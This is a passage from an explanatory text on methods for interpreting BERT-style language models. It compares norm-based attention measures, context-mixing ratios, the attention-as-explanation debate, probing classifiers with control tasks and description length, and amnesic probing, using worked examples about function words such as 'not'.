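Frequent words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. A common word like *not* therefore probably contributes less than its weight suggests. This gives some support to the idea that BERT takes relatively little from function words, which neither a cosine-similarity matrix nor an attention map would show. But the correlation covers the whole vocabulary,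 so *not* could be an exception.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. Matching words by the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and matching them by the longest term gave 25.0%. The measure therefore picks up word correspondences that the weights miss, though matching words correctly is not the same as measuring their influence on a prediction.

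### The rest of the layer

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and normalisation that follow attention. Leaving aside a constant, they could split the result exactly into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of these parts:

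$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from token } i \rVert}$$

If the part from the other tokens has length 1 and the part from the token itself has length 4, the ratio is 1/5, or 20%. The average over all tokens and layers depends heavily on how much of the computation one includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
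|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, lengths and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weights, lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judging by the attention weights alone, almost everything in a token's new vector comes from other tokens, but when the whole attention block is included, most of it comes from the token itself. This fits the training task, since most tokens in a text are visible and the model only has to reproduce them. It also helps explain why other researchers could replace the learned patterns of many heads with uniform attention and lose almost no accuracy.

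In the middle and late layers, the ratio for mask tokens was 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall. Even a ratio of 20% can matter a great deal for a mask token, because the token gets all its information about the other words through attention.

This result partly supports reading each column of a similarity matrix as information about its own word, since a single layer doesn't turn the vector at *not* into a vector about its neighbours. But small changes accumulate over eleven layers, and in base-size BERT frequent words took in more context than rare ones (a rank correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and mixing ratio). The column for *not* is therefore likely to contain more information from other words than the column for a rarer word.

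The ratio leaves out the feed-forward steps and covers one layer at a time. It also compares the lengths of contributions but not their directions, so a long contribution may not affect the choice between two candidates.

### The attention pictures in the 2022 study

Kalouli and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer. Their attention figure has one row per layer and one column per word, and shows two predictions for "A mother is not a [MASK]" and "Joe comes from Athens or [MASK]". They report that the first word receives the most attention throughout the layers, whatever its part of speech. *Not* and *or* receive more attention only in the middle layers, so Kalouli and colleagues infer that the models ignore the logical role of these words.

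The result for the first word counts against this argument. In "A mother is not a [MASK]", the initial article *a* gets more attention than *mother* in every layer, but it is implausible that the model relies on it more. Attention to the first word may be a special case, like attention to separators. If so, attention isn't a general measure of what the model uses, and a pale cell at *not* is weak evidence about whether the model uses that word.

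Models that generate text show a similar pattern, called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a sink forms on the first token even when that token is ordinary, and argues that it prevents the vectors from mixing too much. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which covers five open-weight models, found that the value vector at the sink was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. This resembles the pattern at BERT's separators. Researchers still dispute whether sinks do nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both the view that they are no-ops and a recent argument that they carry global information that affects the output.

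*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes attention sinks to the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gains no new information from attention. This explanation may not apply to BERT, which has no such rule and whose sequences begin with a marker rather than the first word.

The 2022 figure has no columns for the special tokens, the start marker and the separator. Omitting them is common, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns that conclusions based only on attention between words are unwarranted if attention to special tokens affects the model's predictions. In the middle layers, the words may receive less than half of the total attention.

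Heads specialise, so averaging over twelve of them can hide the one that matters. If one head gives *not* a weight of 0.60 and the other eleven give it zero, the average is 0.05. This is well below the 0.125 that each of the eight tokens would get from an even split, so *not* appears to get little attention. Twelve heads that each gave it 0.05 would produce the same colour in a heatmap.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues tested how often the word that a head attends to most is the right one for a given relation. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as *the* to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the fixed distance. No single head did well across all relations; the best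 got 34.5% right, compared with 26.3% for the fixed distance. If BERT has a head that handles negation, finding it would mean checking the heads one by one.

Averaging over texts also loses detail. When Halevi and colleagues summed BERT's attention maps over many texts, they found little except attention from each token to itself and its immediate neighbours, whereas the map for any single text looked quite different.

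The agreement between attention weights and cosine similarities is only partly independent. They are different functions of the vectors in one model, so unusual vectors, as those of very common words may be, can affect both. The researchers also judged both by eye, and they already had an expectation from the similarities when they examined the attention weights.

More importantly, the attention maps don't test the pattern suggested by the similarity matrices, which is a contrast between predictions related to the subject and unrelated ones. Confirming it would require attention to *all* to differ between the same two groups. Kalouli and colleagues instead report a contrast between layers, which could hold even if the pattern in the similarities were an accident.

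### The debate over attention as explanation

By 2022, researchers had argued for three years about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested mainly recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes. For each text, they ranked the words by how much the output changed when each was removed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The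 averages ranged from 0.05 for one class of newsgroup posts to 0.44 for some of the medical notes and sentence pairs.

They then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 on classification tasks, and they often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to *waste*. Moving most of the attention to *was* left the output the same.

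Jain and Wallace acknowledge that removing words is an imperfect test of their importance, that unimportant words may add noise to the rankings, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. Their results also had exceptions, since altering the weights did change the output when the model recognised diabetes from a few telling words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from the rankings but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text may not be ones that any trained model would produce. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

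Their tests supported both sides to some extent:

- Equal weights for every word were almost as good as learned ones on some tasks. For one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Such tasks can't settle the question, because the model barely needs attention.
- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search without affecting the predictions.
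- They gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of an imitator. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered for the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. The 2022 conclusion about ignored function words requires a faithful account, and the existence of the imitators is a reason to hesitate before treating attention as one.

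Neither study tested a transformer, so the numbers don't transfer to BERT, but the likely cause of the problem is also present in BERT. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention failed because the vector at each word already contained information from other words, and BERT mixes words in every layer. In a simpler network that doesn't mix words before the attention layer, the weights agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance (average τ between 0.48 and 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47). Clark and colleagues avoided the problem because they wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, not why it made a particular prediction.

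### The debate since then

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which input words mattered, since other methods exist for that purpose. The field has largely moved away from using attention this way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a progression from attention maps, through criticism of them, to experiments that alter individual heads. On this view, an attention map can suggest a hypothesis about the model, but an intervention is needed to test it.

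Some researchers still use attention as an explanation, but test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, cites both 2019 papers and agrees with the reply. It then removes the sentences with the most attention and measures how the predictions change, which the 2022 study does not do.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after shuffling the token embeddings, swapping positions or adding noise to the attention scores. A plausible attention map is therefore poor evidence that an interpretation of it is correct. The paper also reports that the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding fell substantially by the middle layers, and concludes that the vectors no longer stand for single tokens.

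This is compatible with the finding that each layer mostly preserves a token's own vector. If a layer kept 81% of what it received and these shares simply multiplied, only about 8% would remain after twelve layers, though the real vectors don't combine so neatly. A fall in cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the token's identity is lost, since the layers may have moved it to other directions. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could predict the input token well from BERT's internal vectors, especially in the lower layers.

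In the most relevant recent experiment, Dangal and Shakya (2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*) added a constant to the attention scores of function words (articles and prepositions) and punctuation marks in four models that generate text. At the highest setting, this raised attention to nearby tokens of these kinds by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models predicted no better, the larger LLaMA showed signs of predicting worse, and the effects on OPT cancelled out.

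Yet when the researchers replaced prepositions with a neutral token in OPT, the probability of the right word fell by 0.088 on average. At 16 of 21 distances, it fell more than when they replaced content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

If this holds for BERT, low average attention to *not* is a poor indicator of whether the model uses it. The evidence that it does hold is indirect, though. Their function words don't include *not*, *or* or *all*. They also raised attention in every head at once and confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away.

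### Which questions each picture can answer

In the earlier example with *father* and *mother*, the similarity matrix showed none of the effect of *not*. An attention map would have shown that the model used *not*, which had a weight of 0.5. But *mom* had the same weight, so the two words would have looked equally important, even though *not* had eight times as much effect on the choice.

Attention weights show better than cosine similarity where a head takes its information from, and in which direction the information moves. Unlike similarity, they can also rule out a direct contribution. If every head in a layer gives *not* a weight close to zero when updating the gap, almost nothing passes directly from *not* to the gap in that layer, unless the value vectors are extremely long. The weights have to come from the masked run, separately for each head. Multiplying them by the lengths of the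 transformed vectors would make the answer more accurate, and for BERT this needs no further training or extra runs.

Individual maps are also a good source of hypotheses. CS50's *Attention*, a programming project from Harvard, has students draw all 144 maps for a masked sentence and look for patterns. In its examples, one head attends to the next word, and another seems to link adverbs to their verbs. Such readings are guesses, according to the instructions. One could look for a head that links *not* to the word it negates in the same way, then test the guess by switching that head off.

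A similarity matrix is more useful than attention weights for checking whether two vectors are alike, such as those of *nothing* and *all*. Attention weights don't measure this, because a query can match a key even when the vectors they are computed from are very different.

Neither attention weights nor cosine similarities show whether *not* made *mother* more or less likely. Attention weights are never negative, and a negative cosine similarity doesn't mean that one word lowered the other's score. Both methods also fail to trace effects that reach the gap through the vector at *mom*, and they can't separate the effect of *not* from its joint effect with *mom*. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores on the cue-word test, so they are weak support for the similarity matrices.

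## Comparison with probing classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen property from a model's vectors. It tests whether a vector contains information about that property, while a cosine-similarity matrix shows how alike each pair of vectors is. Training a probe requires many labelled examples, but cosine similarities and attention weights can be computed for any single sentence without extra data.

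*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 in which researchers trained classifiers on static embeddings to predict the grammar and meaning of words. Much of the review is about what a successful probe does and doesn't show.

### Reading singular or plural from the gap

In "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", the missing word is *has*, so the vector at the mask token should contain the information that the verb is singular. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests for this in every layer of BERT, using the BLiMP sentences from its cue-word test. A basic version of the experiment has three steps:

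1. Run BERT on each sentence, save the vector at the mask token in one layer, and label it singular or plural.
2. Train the probe on some of these vectors, leaving BERT's own parameters unchanged.
3. Count how many of the remaining vectors the probe labels correctly.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

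$$P(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot x + b)}}$$

The probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, such as the 50% that guessing would achieve if half the gaps were plural. The input to the first layer provides another baseline, because the vector at the gap contains no information about *Kristen* and differs between sentences only in its position. Any improvement in later layers must come from the context.

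### Similar vectors that a probe can separate

Suppose that *have* has the vector (10, 1) and *has* has the vector (10, −1). Their dot product is 99 and both have length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. A linear probe with the weights $a = (0, 5)$ and $b = 0$ gives *have* a 99.3% probability of being plural and *has* a 0.7% probability. The probe can separate the two words because it ignores the first coordinate, which accounts for nearly all of the similarity. Rogue dimensions can hide differences between real vectors in the same way.

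A pale cell does not show that information about a function word is missing. Suppose *mother* has the vector (10, 1) in sentences with *not* and (10, −1) in sentences with *also*, and the vector at *not* is (0, 5). The cell for *mother* and *not* is then $5/(5\sqrt{101})$, or 0.10, which would look almost white. Yet the probe can detect from the vector of *mother* alone whether the sentence contained *not*. Nastase and Merlo found a real case in Electra, where classifiers could extract much the same information from vectors that were almost at right angles.

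### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with many parameters may succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the word *walk* as a verb without using information about its grammatical role.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these meaningless labels. They call this a control task. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, with 45 parts of speech:

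| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly better than the linear one on the real task, but it is far better at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

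*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, treats high selectivity as evidence that the vectors encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive because the probe may have used irrelevant features.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. In a control task, *love* is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. It scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, probably because a model's vectors identify the word itself, which is all a probe needs to predict random labels.

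The standard control task would not work for the gap in a masked sentence, because every gap contains the same mask token and would get the same random label. One could instead assign a random label to each cue word, so that *Kristen* might be labelled plural and *museums* singular. A probe that did well on these labels would have learned which cue word the sentence contained, not that word's grammatical number.

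### Accuracy and effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one needs far more training data or a much larger network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in their score, the description length. They imagine one person who has the vectors and their labels, and another who has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the first person must send so that the second can recover all the labels.

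In one version, called online coding, the first person sends the labels in blocks. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If the probe gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

Suppose we encode 100 singular or plural labels. The first 10 take one bit each, because there is no trained probe yet. A probe trained on these gives the right label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 30, which take 9.7 bits in total. After training on all 40, it gives the right label a probability of 0.95 for each of the last 60, which take 4.4 bits in total. The full code is 24.1 bits long. If the probe had learned nothing from the first 10 labels but had done equally well on the last 60, the code would be 44.4 bits long. The final accuracy would be the same, but the longer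 code would show that the property was harder to learn.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe. On the static embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the embeddings contain more information about random labels than about parts of speech. The description lengths gave the correct ranking, with 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

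A probe can also be highly accurate on an untrained model. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random numbers, a probe still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model's first layer. The description length was 53% greater for the random version. Researchers still use description length, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

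### Do context-mixing scores agree with probes?

Mohebbi and colleagues used online coding for their singular and plural labels. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the description length. Compression is 1 for random guessing and 100/24.1, or 4.1, in the example above.

They then asked whether the gap's vector is easier to read in layers where the gap draws more on the cue word. For each layer, they measured the share of the total score that each method gave the cue word, and correlated these shares with the compression in the same layers. The results for BERT without fine-tuning were:

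| Method | Rank correlation with the probe |
|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 |
| Attention weights multiplied by vector lengths | 0.52 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 |
| Random scores | −0.07 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | −0.96 |

Value Zeroing, which removes a word's value vectors and measures the effect on the gap, agreed most closely with the probe. Raw attention did little better than random scores, which is another reason not to use it to confirm a similarity matrix.

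However, the correlations should be interpreted with caution. Base-size BERT has only twelve layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. The probe's performance also rises with depth, so any score that rises with depth will correlate with it. The gradient method, which depends on how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's vector, gives the cue word its highest scores in the early layers, which is enough to produce a correlation close to −1.

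The two measures also differ in scope, since a probe uses all the information accumulated at the masked position by a given layer, while Value Zeroing measures what that layer adds. It would be better to compare Value Zeroing with the gain in compression from one layer to the next. Some evidence of this kind exists for the fine-tuned model, where compression jumped at layer 4 (from 1.52 to 1.72) and layer 9 (from 2.03 to 2.45), and Value Zeroing gave the cue word more weight in the same two layers. The comparison did not include cosine similarities between words.

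### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe with a short description length shows only that a property can be read from a model's vectors, and the model may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still read it from the models' vectors.

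In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its vectors. They train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the directions the probe relies on, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to the prediction head and measure how often it still predicts the right word. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

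They used the same version of BERT as the 2022 study of function words. For masked words, the results for three of their six properties were:

| | Part of speech | Type of name | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 84.4% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| Share of the most common label | 31.8% | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| Right words before removal | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Right words after removal | 33.3% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
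| Right words after random removal | 54.6% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

A probe could identify parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but only removing the part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy much. When the words were visible instead of masked, removing the phrase-start information raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

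The layer where a property is easiest to detect can also differ from the layer where it most affects predictions. For masked words, probes could identify parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing part-of-speech information harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The 2022 study chose layer 11 because of research on where BERT captures meaning, but such findings do not show where the model uses it.

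Deleting directions can destroy more than the intended property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments on visible words. For two of the properties, the original method did less damage than deleting the same number of random directions, so its effect was not evidence that BERT used those properties. For each of the two, the method had deleted more than 700 directions from vectors of 768 numbers.

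Mean projection, one of two more precise methods they tested, deletes only one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the average vector for the label and the average for all the others. In the example with *have* (10, 1) and *has* (10, −1), the difference is (0, 2). Deleting its direction turns both vectors into (10, 0), so no probe can tell them apart.

With mean projection, removing the property did more damage than random deletion in all three cases, but the effects were smaller than in the original study. Removing the twelve basic parts of speech reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 87%, whereas originally it fell to 62%. BERT does use parts of speech, but the earlier figure exaggerated how much. The result for phrase starts is less open to this objection, because even the cruder method did almost no harm there.

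*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions as controls, and compares each result with the spread of its control. It reports that the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages, so comparing a result with a single random run could mislead.

Models clearly use some of the information that probes can read. Belinkov also describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust the vectors of a recurrent language model. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

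These methods could test the 2022 conclusion about function words more directly than a matrix can. One could train a probe to classify whether a sentence contains *and* or *or* from the vector in the gap, then test it on sentences with new nouns. If the probe fails, little information about the function word may have reached the gap, although a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. If it succeeds, one could remove that information by mean projection and check whether forbidden words rise in the ranking after *or*. If the ranking doesn't change, that would suggest that the prediction head doesn't use the information the probe detects.

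### The case for similarity scores

A similarity score needs no labels or training, and it adds no classifier that could learn the task by itself. For this reason, Belinkov recommends methods without learned parameters where possible, such as those based on attention weights or on distances between word vectors.

Sevastjanova and colleagues developed the similarity scores in *LMFingerprints* partly because some findings from probes "remain inconclusive". One probing study found that BERT represents parts of speech best in its first two layers, and another found that it does so in layers 6 to 8. Sevastjanova and colleagues instead checked how often a word's nearest neighbours have the same part of speech. Matches were most common in layers 3 and 4, which they consider closer to the first study's result. Their scores also agreed with earlier probes on several other properties, and they conclude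 that the two methods can serve as alternatives to each other.

The agreement supports using their scores to find the layers where a property is most prominent. This support does not extend to the matrices, because the part-of-speech score has a target property and labels, which the researchers got from an automatic tagger, while a plain cosine similarity has neither. *Mother* and *mom* might have similar vectors because both are singular nouns, because both refer to parents, or because of a rogue dimension, and the colour of their cell does not show which. Similarly, a white cell at *not* does not show which information the two vectors fail to share.

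A probe's target makes its result easier to interpret but limits what researchers can discover, because they have to choose the property in advance. Belinkov notes that this often restricts them to properties with existing labelled data, mostly in English. Similarity scores are better suited to exploration, when researchers don't yet know which property to test.

Sevastjanova and colleagues also see a contradiction between probing results, which indicate that these models encode detailed linguistic information, and tests in which the same models fail on negation. Amnesic probing suggests that both results can hold, because a model can encode a distinction without using it in its predictions.

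### Four methods compared

A probe describes a pattern across many sentences, so it cannot by itself explain why BERT predicted *mother* in one of them. The other three methods can examine a single sentence, but only an intervention measures a context word's influence.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine matrix | Do the vectors of two words point in similar directions? | One sentence; a corpus if the vectors need standardising | The cell for *not* is pale, so the model ignored *not*. |
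| Attention weights | From which tokens does a head take value vectors, and in what proportions? | One sentence | *Mom* has the largest weight, so it had the largest effect on the prediction. |
| Probe | Can a classifier read a chosen property from a vector? | Many labelled sentences and a control | A probe can detect negation, so the model uses it to choose a word. |
| Intervention | How much does the prediction, or the vector behind it, change when a word's contribution changes? | One sentence and a replacement for the word or its vectors | Removing one word changes nothing, so the model cannot use that word. |
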